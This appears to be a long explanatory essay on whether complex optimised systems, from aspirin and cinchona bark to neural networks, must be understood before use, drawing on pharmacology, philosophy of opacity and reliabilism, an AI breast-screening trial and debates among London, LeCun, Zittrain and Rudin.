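# Whether complex optimised systems must be understood before they are used

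## What it means to use a system before it is understood

Many useful things came into use before anyone could explain how they work. They include drugs, traditional tools and remedies, and, most recently, neural networks, which are computer programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing by hand. All of these are *optimised systems*, meaning systems that repeated selection or adjustment has shaped towards some result. Doctors, engineers and philosophers disagree about how well people should understand such a system before relying on it. Aspirin is a good first example because people used it for most of a century before they could say what it does in the body.

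### Aspirin from 1899 to 1995

Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German firm Bayer, prepared a pure sample of acetylsalicylic acid on 10 August 1897. Bayer's research director tested the compound on animals and found that it reduced fever, pain and inflammation, but nobody at the company knew how it worked. Bayer still put it on sale in 1899 under the name Aspirin, according to *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*, a review of the family of anti-inflammatory drugs that includes aspirin.

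The first real explanation of how aspirin works came in 1971 from John Vane, a pharmacologist at the Wellcome laboratories in England. *Aspirin* (Paez Espinosa, Murad and Khasawneh, 2011) describes his experiment. Vane took fluid from broken-up guinea pig lung cells and added arachidonic acid, the fatty acid from which the body makes prostaglandins (hormone-like substances involved in fever and inflammation). He then added different amounts of aspirin or one of two related drugs. After half an hour at 37°C, he estimated how much prostaglandin had formed by testing the mixture on a piece of rat colon, a tissue that responds to it. The more of the drug he had added, the less prostaglandin formed. Morphine, a painkiller, and hydrocortisone, an anti-inflammatory, had no such effect, so it was not common to all painkillers or all anti-inflammatories.

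Vane had found a step that aspirin blocks, but the molecular details took longer. Aronson (2020), in *When I Use a Word . . . Nobel prizes in pharmacology*, notes that the enzyme at that step got its name, cyclo-oxygenase or COX, in 1974. Biochemists isolated it in 1976 and cloned it in 1988. Then Loll, Picot and Garavito (1995), in *The structural basis of aspirin activity inferred from the crystal structure*, published an X-ray structure of the enzyme disabled by a close chemical relative of aspirin. Aspirin attaches a small acetyl group to one amino acid inside the narrow channel that arachidonic acid has to enter. The acetyl group obstructs the channel but barely changes the enzyme's shape.

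### Four degrees of understanding

Aspirin was partly understood before 1971 and still not fully understood afterwards. A person might know at least four different things about it.

The least a user can know about a system is that it works. *Performance evidence*, meaning evidence from trials, tests or use that a system gives the wanted result, whatever the reason, is enough to show this. But it can be unclear in what sense a system works. Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported in 1763 that powdered willow bark, which contains chemical relatives of aspirin, had relieved "agues" (fevers) in about 50 people. Wood (2015), in *From plant extract to molecular panacea*, points out that a few of them recovered only partly until Stone added Peruvian bark, the source of quinine. Those few probably had malaria. Willow bark lowers a fever, while quinine kills the malaria parasite, and Stone had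 no way to tell whether a remedy was relieving the symptom or treating its cause.

A person understands a drug better if they also know what it acts on in the body. Vane's result narrowed aspirin's target to one step in the body's chemistry, and the isolation of COX five years later identified the molecule involved in that step.

Knowing the chain of causes means being able to trace each step from the drug to the result. A system's *mechanism* is its parts and the interactions by which they produce its behaviour, and a *mechanistic explanation* explains the behaviour in those terms. There is a good mechanistic explanation of how aspirin helps to prevent heart attacks. Platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, use COX to make thromboxane, a substance that causes them to clump. Aspirin permanently disables their COX, and they cannot make more because they have no nucleus. The effect therefore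 lasts until the body has produced new platelets, which takes 8 to 11 days. This explains why 75 milligrams a day helps to prevent heart attacks and strokes, even though that dose is too small to have much effect on the rest of the body.

The fourth and most demanding kind of knowledge is the ability to predict what the drug will do in conditions that nobody has tried. In this debate, *understanding* means a grasp of the mechanism good enough to make such predictions. It comes in degrees, and recent work on cancer shows that it is still patchy for aspirin. In *Aspirin prevents metastasis by limiting platelet TXA2 suppression of T cell immunity*, Yang, Yamashita-Kanemaru and colleagues (2025) found that in mice, thromboxane from platelets suppresses T cells, the immune cells that attack stray tumour cells. Aspirin lifted this suppression, and fewer tumours spread. Pooled results from human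 trials had already linked daily aspirin to less spread of cancer. From these findings, one would expect older people who take aspirin daily to die of cancer less often.

In the ASPREE trial, people taking aspirin died of cancer more often than people taking a dummy pill. ASPREE was a *randomised trial*, which assigns people to treatments by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the treatment. It gave 19,114 older Australians and Americans either 100 milligrams of aspirin or a dummy pill each day. In *THE ASPREE STUDY*, Murray, McNeil and Eldadah (2019) called the trend towards more deaths on aspirin, driven by cancer, a surprise. *Cancer Incidence and Mortality With Aspirin in Older Adults* (2026) reported a longer follow-up, with a median of 8.6 years. The aspirin group developed cancer at about the same rate as the other group, but its rate of death from cancer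 was 15% higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 29%. The excess did not continue after the trial treatment ended. The mouse pathway gave no reason to expect the human result, although the two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because mice with injected tumour cells differ from 75-year-olds in many ways.

### How selection produces things that work

A system can come to work well with no theory behind it, because selection requires only a supply of variants and some process that copies or keeps the ones with better results. With enough repetition, the results improve. Nobody has to know why a variant works, since one that succeeds for an unknown cause survives just as readily as one that somebody could explain.

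Evolution produces useful systems without anyone looking for them, and willows did not evolve salicylates to treat human headaches. When a virus infects a tobacco plant, the plant gives off methyl salicylate vapour, and Wood describes evidence that neighbouring plants convert it back into salicylic acid and switch on their own defences. This chemical alarm system presumably spread because plants that had it left more descendants.

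In a craft tradition people do the selecting, and they generally have theories, but the theories don't need to be right. Quechua people in South America used cinchona bark to treat shivering and malaria, and Jesuit missionaries brought it to Europe in 1632, long before anyone knew of quinine or the malaria parasite. How quinine kills the parasite is still not fully clear. Stone had two reasons for trying willow. It tasted bitter, like cinchona, and it grew in wet places, where agues were common, which fitted a false maxim that remedies lie close to the causes of disease. The same reasoning could have recommended many useless plants. Stone's evidence for willow came from giving it to feverish people for five years. Psychologists have since studied how far such trial and error can carry a technology, using a wheel that volunteers adjust to make it roll faster.

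Training a neural network resembles selection, except that it makes small adjustments instead of keeping the variants that survive. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Suppose the network has to judge whether an X-ray shows a broken bone. The picture goes in as a list of brightness values. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those values by its own weights, adds up the products and passes a number on to the next layer. Each later layer does the same with the numbers it receives, and the last one gives a single score for "broken". The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless.

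Training then repeats one step an enormous number of times. The computer runs the network on X-rays that doctors have already labelled and measures how far the scores are from the right answers. For every weight it calculates the slope, that is, how fast the error would grow if that weight went up a little. Then it moves each weight slightly the other way:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

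With a weight of 0.50, a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. One such change has almost no effect, but millions of them can produce a very accurate network. The engineers then check the network on X-rays that were not used in training. The "right answer" can take other forms. A language model begins by learning to predict the next piece of a text, and Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, describes systems that receive only a broad target, such as winning a game of Go, without feedback on individual moves.

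Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose a network's general design, its learning rule and the material it learns from. They do not set the weights, so they do not fully determine how the network solves its problem. They can usually read every weight, but the weights are hard to interpret because they interact in complicated ways, and what the network has learned may not correspond to any single weight. Bayer's chemists in 1899 had never seen the part their drug acted on, whereas a network's developers can examine every part but do not know how the parts together produce the network's behaviour. *Interpretability* research tries to explain this, or to build models that people can follow from the start.

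### Opaque to whom?

In the 1670s the physician Robert Talbor treated Charles II of England for malaria with a secret potion. Louis XIV of France then paid Talbor 2,000 gold crowns and a pension for curing the king's son, on terms that kept the recipe secret until Talbor's death. The potion was rose leaves, lemon juice and cinchona bark in wine. Until the recipe was revealed, the two kings did not know what was in it. Talbor did, but neither he nor anyone else at the time knew what the bark did to a malarial patient.

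People use the word *opaque* for both situations, and philosophers have tried to define it more precisely. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person and a time: a process is opaque to someone who does not, at that time, know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Durán and Formanek defined it in terms of justification, so that a process is opaque to people who lack access to the steps that justify its result and cannot survey them all. In practice, one of these conditions can hold without the other. Louis lacked access, while a developer with a billion weights on a disk has access but cannot survey them. Here, a system is opaque to a person who cannot survey or follow its steps from input to output.

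If "all the elements" were taken literally, nearly everything would be opaque to nearly everybody. Zednik answers that different people need to know different elements. A bank clerk who runs a loan-scoring program needs to know what to type in and which output to pass on, while the engineer who repairs it needs to know what happens in between.

Müller distinguishes kinds of opacity by who lacks an explanation. Opacity is "shallow" when, for example, a bank rejects a credit card application and could find out why but doesn't tell the applicant. With many trained networks, the experts don't know why either, and this is what people usually mean by a black box. Müller reserves "deep opacity" for systems that experts could not figure out even with their best efforts. It seems hard to show that a particular network is deeply opaque, since better methods of analysis might always explain it later.

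In an intermediate case, different people understand different parts of a system, but nobody understands the whole. Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT, once heard a speaker complain that fewer than 20% of Americans know how their telephone works, and wondered whether anyone does, given the satellites, routing rules, noise-suppression algorithms and company finances involved. The February 2026 blog post *Nobody knows how the whole system works* retells this story to suggest that AI-written software only worsens a condition engineers have long lived with. Some commenters disagreed, and they seem to be right. For nearly every part of the telephone network, there is someone who understands it and can be found when it fails. If an AI writes the code and nobody ever understands it, there is no such person. Users who don't know how a system works can often rely on other people's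 knowledge, but if nobody knows, they can rely only on evidence of how well it performs.

### Using, altering and extrapolating

Arguments about whether to "trust" an opaque system often run together three decisions that call for different amounts of knowledge.

Deciding whether to use a system as it is, for the purpose people have tested, requires the least understanding of how it works. Regulators regularly approve treatments without knowing their mechanism. *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy* (Simon, Bozenhardt and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 27 cell therapies (treatments made of living human cells) that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved by February 2024. For four of them, including one for prostate cancer and one for melanoma, the official documents state that nobody knows how the product works.

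It is harder to decide whether to alter a system that is not understood. Makers of cell therapies face this difficulty even when they want to change nothing, because they need a laboratory test to show that each new batch matches the old ones, and such a test is hard to design without knowing which property of the cells matters. Still, people sometimes improve a system without understanding it. Bayer's chemists added the acetyl group because the older drug, sodium salicylate, upset the stomach. That group permanently blocks the COX channel, so they had unknowingly made a drug that would later help to prevent heart attacks. Changes based on knowledge of the mechanism also sometimes cause harm. After biochemists discovered a second form of the enzyme, COX-2, with a slightly roomier channel, chemists designed drugs to fit only that form and spare the stomach. Wood recounts that the drugs also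 upset a balance between substances that promote clotting and substances that oppose it. Heart attacks and strokes increased, and most of the drugs came off the market.

Trusting a system outside its test conditions requires *extrapolation*, which means applying a result to people, places or circumstances other than those it came from. The ASPREE trial in older people showed that extrapolation can go badly wrong even for aspirin, a drug with a century of use and a well-understood target.

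There are roughly three positions on whether a complex system must be understood before it is used. The first is that good test results are enough. This view draws support from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. The second is that understanding must come before use, at least where a failure would be serious, because tests only cover the conditions that somebody thought to include. The third is that a sensible decision weighs trials and knowledge of mechanisms together, because trials show that an effect is real and knowledge of mechanisms suggests where else to expect it.

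## The case for relying on tests of performance

People who think good test results are enough usually argue that in many fields the explanations are less reliable than the test results, so refusing to use a system until someone can explain it does more harm than good. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019, against critics who wanted hospitals to avoid neural networks whose diagnoses nobody could explain.

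### Why medicine is a poor match for bridge-building

The demand that experts explain themselves goes back to Aristotle, according to London. A healer might learn from long experience to recommend chicken without knowing why it is good for people. A theorist might know that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean. Someone with a complete science of medicine would know both, and so would know that chicken is healthy because it is lean. But Aristotle also noticed that experienced people often get better results than people who know only the theory. He thought that anyone who had to choose should prefer knowing the particular facts, because treating a patient means choosing a particular food.

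Structural engineers know which features of the site and the materials matter, can measure them, and can calculate how a bridge will behave under load to within a useful margin. They can also tell clients which parts of the design are negotiable. London replies that engineers can do this because they know nearly all the causes at work in a bridge, while doctors are far from knowing all those at work in a patient. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, but why it works is still uncertain. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of those that reach the last and largest stage of trials fail there. London also lists treatments that were based on plausible theories but harmed patients until trials exposed the harm. A randomised trial can establish that a treatment causes a result even if every theory about how it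 works is wrong.

Supporters of performance tests also compare the network with the doctors who would otherwise do its work. Patients in a clinic often differ from the people in trials, so doctors adjust for age, sex and other illnesses in ways that no trial has validated. They rely on associations they have picked up over a career and often cannot put into words, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust differently. A hospital that rejects a network for being opaque therefore gets another opaque system whose accuracy is harder to measure.

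London doubts that calling a medical model "interpretable" would mean much. If the word means that someone can give a plausible account of a decision afterwards, people and neural networks both qualify, though the account may be unrelated to how the decision was made. Neither qualifies if a person must be able to step through every calculation. A less accurate test misses more illnesses or sends more healthy people for needless procedures. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless somebody can show that patients gain something to offset these harms.

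London argues only against a *blanket* preference, and attaches strict conditions to the alternative. Regulators would clear each system only for the task on which researchers had validated it, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. Developers would test it on data from several settings, look for conditions in which it fails, compare it with ordinary care in a trial, and keep auditing it after hospitals adopted it. A model that correctly predicts which pneumonia patients will die under current treatment would not be approved to decide who needs treatment. So the argument supports using a system as it is, for a tested purpose, but not altering it or using it elsewhere. It also leaves room for good explanations. Many medical theories have been bad, which is a reason to test theories and perhaps to distrust them, but not to ignore one that has survived testing.

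### Artefacts before theories

Engineers who build neural networks have had a similar dispute. In December 2017 the Google researcher Ali Rahimi caused controversy when he accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and said that "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). According to the blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), Rahimi meant that the field was accumulating tricks that worked in practice but that hardly anyone understood. The post adds that alchemists also made many useful discoveries.

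Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and, worse, wrong. He wrote in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that, in the history of technology, the working object has nearly always come before the theory: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He explained that theorists left to themselves study simple things, and take up a complicated one only after it has become useful. He likened complaining that a successful field lacks a theory to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who later worked out the theory of heat engines.

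The reply's stronger argument is about neural networks. Training a model is like walking downhill on a landscape where height represents error. For the "convex" methods that theorists liked, the landscape is a single bowl, so any downhill path leads to the lowest level. A neural network's landscape can have many hollows, and no theorem guaranteed that training would end up in a good one. It generally did, but LeCun says researchers still dropped neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs. He compares this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

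Even if LeCun's history is right, it only supports inventing things before anyone understands them. A hospital that installs a method nobody understands puts its patients at risk, while the laboratory that developed it risked only its time, so the hospital needs a kind of evidence that the telescope and the steam engine don't provide. LeCun's list also contains only successes. Many practices without a theory behind them, including the alchemists' attempts to make gold, never worked. The telescope was different because people could look through it and see that it worked.

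LeCun still holds most of this view. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun looks forward to models of cells, materials and turbulent fluids that predict well, and much faster than a calculation from physical laws, though they may explain nothing. But he also warns that developers cannot train a language model on every question, and that a system that seemed brilliant on familiar questions "suddenly looks totally stupid" outside its training. He adds that industrial laboratories can fool themselves about results that no outsider has challenged. This amounts to saying that, before anyone relies on performance evidence, somebody with no stake in the system should have had a chance to make it fail.

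LeCun has also been working on the theory. *LeJEPA* (2025), which he wrote with Randall Balestriero, deals with networks that learn to predict an abstract summary of their input instead of every detail. Such a network can "collapse", giving every input the same summary, which makes prediction easy but useless. LeCun and Balestriero complain that practical advances in this area are outpacing the study of the networks' inner workings, and they set out to replace rules of thumb with provable methods. This is a smaller change of position than it looks, because in 2017 LeCun had told Rahimi to fix the lack of theory instead of complaining about it.

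### How anyone knows that a system is reliable

London and LeCun both assume that people can tell when something works. In *Grounds for trust*, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek try to explain what that involves. Their theory, computational reliabilism, builds on a version of reliabilism that the philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes another good cup likely, unlike a lucky cup from a bad machine. Durán and Formanek apply this idea to computer simulations, arguing that a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, whether or not anyone can follow the steps.

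The paper gives four grounds for calling a simulation reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build models with different structures and see whether they agree, as one team did with two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy.
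- The record of successes and failures of the methods that went into the program.
- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

A high test score is only part of the case for relying on a system, as Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency*. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given one random photograph from each group, it would rate the criminal's face as the more criminal about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give, so the network had not just memorised the pictures. Durán still denies that these results could justify believing that a stranger is a criminal.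 Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no information about either.

Durán therefore wants evidence, besides technical performance, that the system fits with established knowledge of its subject and that a wider community has debated it and tried to replicate its results. These requirements make the position much more plausible, but they also move it some way from the claim that good test results are enough. Somebody has to understand criminality, or cancer, well enough to see whether the test measured the right thing, even though nobody has to understand the inside of the network.

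The main objection to computational reliabilism is that the reliability has to be established too. Suppose a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts from random arrangements of households. If the random-number generator is faulty, the results are worthless however good the rest of the program is. So someone must test the generator, and then someone must show that the test is reliable. Traditional reliabilists avoid this regress by saying that the process only has to *be* reliable, and that the believer need not know it is. That may be enough for a philosopher assessing someone else's belief, but a hospital choosing between two programs needs to know which one is reliable. *Grounds for trust* accepts this and asks for a chain of reliable methods, each with reasons behind it, but concedes in a footnote that it cannot say where the chain ends.

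The regress does not obviously favour understanding, though, because an engineer's knowledge of a mechanism also rests on instruments and earlier experiments that someone had to check. A more practical difficulty is that the indicators of reliability can conflict, and Durán admits to having no general rule for weighing them when they do. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers this problem for a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic program. Following whichever is more reliable may not settle the disagreement, because the answer can depend on which cases are compared. For example, the program might do better over all patients, but the doctor might do better on patients like the one in the room. Recent statements of the theory are correspondingly modest. In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), reliability gives a user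 only "defeasible" reasons, meaning reasons that later evidence can overturn, to let an output count in a decision.

Astronomers cannot visit a black hole to see whether a picture of it is right, and they are considering machine learning to work through a growing backlog of telescope data. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can establish that such a method is reliable without understanding its inner workings, provided that the training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities, astronomers track the biases each design choice might introduce, and the method first gives accurate results for objects that other methods have already measured. The first condition responds to a case in cosmology in which a model estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10% from a single galaxy, but models trained on one family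 of simulations failed on another. Doboszewski and Elder would distrust any discovery that rested mainly on machine learning, with no independent evidence and no separate argument that the method is reliable. They see little need to make the network explainable where astronomers can check its results with other methods.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

In medicine the independent check can be a randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the ordinary kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that decided whether one or two radiologists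 would read it, and marked suspicious spots for them.

With the software, screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a difference of 67 in every 1,000 cancers. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, meaning that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the extra detections did not come from simply flagging more people. Radiologists also did 44.2% less reading, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review. On London's argument, refusing the software until someone can explain it would mean missing those 67 cancers.

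The figure needs some care, however. The percentages are shares of all the cancers that came to light, either at screening or afterwards. The ones that came to light afterwards are *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. The rates per 1,000 women show where the improvement came from:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
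|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total | 7.95 | 6.76 |

Dividing the first row by the total gives the two percentages, apart from rounding. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours at the start. Yet the software group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening and only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. On these figures, most of the additional tumours would not have been found in the following two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, which is the purpose of screening. Others may have been cancers that would never have troubled the woman, so finding them led to needless treatment. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, leans towards the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread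 to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable evidence, but counting deaths over a longer period would be better, and the trial's published results do not include them.

The trial also did not show that the software reduces interval cancers, the main outcome. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the software if the interval cancer rate was no more than 20% above the ordinary rate. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the software passed, but the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance. The software did not improve detection of in-situ cancers, which have not yet grown into the surrounding tissue.

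The result also comes from only one way of dividing the work between software and radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews it alongside a trial in which software replaced one of the two radiologists and a Korean study in which it assisted a single one. The review calculates an average effect across the three but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions. A different product, from Google, did well on 115,973 stored British mammograms. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 sites ran it on new cases, the mix of images had shifted and the developers had to reset the score at which it flagged a case.

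### When users can check each answer

A hospital can run a trial to measure how often a system is right. Sometimes people can instead check each answer as it arrives, which is better because the system's reliability then hardly matters. Mathematics provides the clearest recent example.

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone locally: points close together never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that when the determinant is a constant other than zero, a polynomial map can undo the original everywhere. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that the company's AI model Fable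 had helped to find. It takes three numbers x, y and z to these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone who remembers some school algebra can check half of the claim. The map sends (x, y, z) = (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). It sends (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same point. There, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first line is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two lines are 0. Because two different points give the same result, the map has no inverse. The other half of the claim is that the determinant is constant, and a longer but routine calculation shows that it is −2 everywhere.

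Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified both halves of the counterexample within about a day of its announcement, using Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. They didn't need to know how Fable had found the map, or how often Fable is wrong about mathematics. Finding the map was harder than checking it. For a map of this complexity, 1,329 coefficients in the determinant must all be zero, and Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, thought it very unlikely that a brute-force search would find one.

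Mathematicians then tried to understand why it works, although its correctness was no longer in doubt. Tao starts from multiplication. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic. If a cubic has three different linear factors A, B and C, it can come from A × BC, B × AC or C × AB, so three inputs share one output. But as long as the linear and quadratic polynomials have no root in common and their scale is fixed, a small change to them always changes the product. Multiplication is therefore a map that can be undone locally but not globally. Tao must then show that a certain slice of this setting is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He confirms this by calculation, but admits he has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

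*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) generalises a geometric explanation that David Speyer gave four days after the first counterexample was announced. It provides a method for building counterexamples in every dimension above two, with as many starting points landing on the same spot as one likes. Checking the first map was enough to accept it, and the explanation showed where to look for others. The two-dimensional case is still open.

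A mathematical counterexample is easier to check than results in most subjects, because mathematicians agree exactly on what would count as one. Even so, Ramos and colleagues had to write the definitions of the determinant and of an invertible map into Isabelle, and a person has to confirm that those definitions match the conjecture. Computer programs are harder to check, since running one shows only what it does with the inputs somebody tried. As LeCun and Manyika discuss, most of what a language model produces can't be run, so a person has to judge whether the answer was good.

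It often helps to treat a network's output as a lead to investigate. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede 2022) describes researchers who suspected a link between the geometry of knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict one from the other. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and analysis of the network suggested that three geometric quantities mattered most. Mathematicians used these to frame a conjecture, which they then had to justify by ordinary means, so the network's opacity did no harm. Duede thinks opacity does harm when the output is itself the finding, or the basis for a high-stakes decision, because a good score on test cases usually isn't enough justification by scientific standards. London would answer that medicine seldom meets that standard, with or without a network.

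The Swedish screening programme used its software in both of these ways. A suspicious spot marked on a mammogram is a lead that a radiologist can check, if necessary with a biopsy. A low risk score is closer to a decision, because it means that only one radiologist will read the image. If that radiologist also sees nothing, no further test follows, and a mistake is discovered only if the woman later develops a cancer that someone can trace back to that image. For women with low scores, the hospital therefore has to rely on the error rate from earlier groups of women, and on the current women being similar enough for that rate to hold.

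## The case for understanding before use

People who want understanding before use doubt that a hospital that doesn't know how its program works can tell whether its new patients are similar enough to earlier ones. They also have objections that would apply even to a program with an excellent record.

### Intellectual debt

The drug modafinil, sold as Provigil, keeps people awake. It passed enough tests to be approved, but the leaflet in the box states that its mechanism is unknown. Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, uses the term *intellectual debt* for what people take on when they use an answer that works and put off finding out why. Sometimes they find out quickly, sometimes after most of a century, as with aspirin, and sometimes never. Zittrain thinks it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug for lack of an explanation, but he worries that machine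 learning spreads the drug industry's habit of trial and error to almost every field at once.

One reason to worry about using unexplained systems is that they can interact with each other. Ten drugs can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty drugs can form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Nobody can run a trial of every combination, so doctors discover many harmful interactions only after patients have suffered them. Someone who knows that the same liver enzyme breaks down two drugs can anticipate a harmful interaction between them without a trial.

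Zittrain's example from computing is a used biology book that two sellers offered on Amazon in 2011 for more than $1.7 million. The first seller set its price at 99.83% of the second's, presumably to undercut it slightly. The second set its price at 127.059% of the first's, presumably because it didn't have the book and would have to buy it from the first. Each round of repricing therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.27. At one round a day, a $100 book would reach $1.7 million in about six weeks.

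Zittrain expects thousands of trained networks to interact far less predictably than two simple formulas. But the pricing example only partly supports the case for understanding. Each seller could have explained its own rule perfectly, but neither knew how the two rules would behave together. A price ceiling would also have prevented the absurd price without anyone understanding what caused it.

Intellectual debt may also discourage people from looking for explanations. Companies own much of the data that machine learning needs, and they may be satisfied with predictions that sell. If public funding also goes to prediction, fewer scientists will work on theory. Zittrain thinks this would remove a useful warning, since people with a theory can notice when events stop fitting it. He proposes a modest remedy: tracking where unexplained answers are in use, having developers deposit their data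 and algorithms for outsiders to study, and starting with the uses where mistakes would be most serious.

For more than a century, medicine has used treatments without knowing how they work, and patients are better off for it. This is a good argument against banning unexplained systems. But drugs are easier to monitor than software. The molecule in an aspirin tablet stays the same from year to year, doctors report side effects, and regulators can withdraw a drug. A software company can change a model overnight, and another company's model may already depend on its output. The history of medicine therefore supports using unexplained systems where somebody tracks them about as carefully as drugs, which is close to what Zittrain asks for.

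The evidence that having answers discourages theoretical work is weaker. Pharmacologists studied aspirin because it was useful, and mathematicians began explaining the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture within days of seeing it.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this debt is unnecessary. Many developers train an opaque model and then build a simpler one to explain it. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such explanations cannot be fully faithful to the original. If the simple model always matched the opaque one, nobody would need the opaque one. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which.

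An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produced them. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Saliency maps can mislead in a similar way. They highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer, but they don't show how the network used those parts. In one example, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

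Rudin's alternative is to train a model that people can read in the first place. One of her methods, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules that makes this total as small as possible:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules. It predicted a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicted no arrest for everyone else. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 entries, independently of the others, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain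 at least one mistake.

This comparison is a weak test of whether neural networks are worth using despite their opacity. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that human experts designed it and that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that keeping COMPAS secret did not make it more accurate, but gives little evidence about whether complexity would.

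Her work on New York's electricity grid is more relevant. Her team predicted failures from messy records, some dating from the 1890s, and the algorithms it tried performed within 1% of each other. Readable models let the team see mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset would not show this benefit.

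Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how well readable models do on the same task.

### Where readable models match opaque ones

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a reason to expect simple models to match complex ones on some problems but not on others. Two defendants can have identical records, yet only one is arrested again. On a noisy problem like this, no model can get close to perfect accuracy, and many different models do about equally well. If there are enough good models, some of them are probably simple. A photograph of a chair, however, always shows a chair, so noise limits the accuracy of complicated models much less. Huge neural networks dominate work on images and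 language.

This is more cautious than *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), in which Rudin and colleagues said that interpretable models could solve even the most difficult computer vision benchmarks. Both statements can be true, since a neural network can have some readable parts, but the newer one gives much less reason to expect a readable replacement for a language model.

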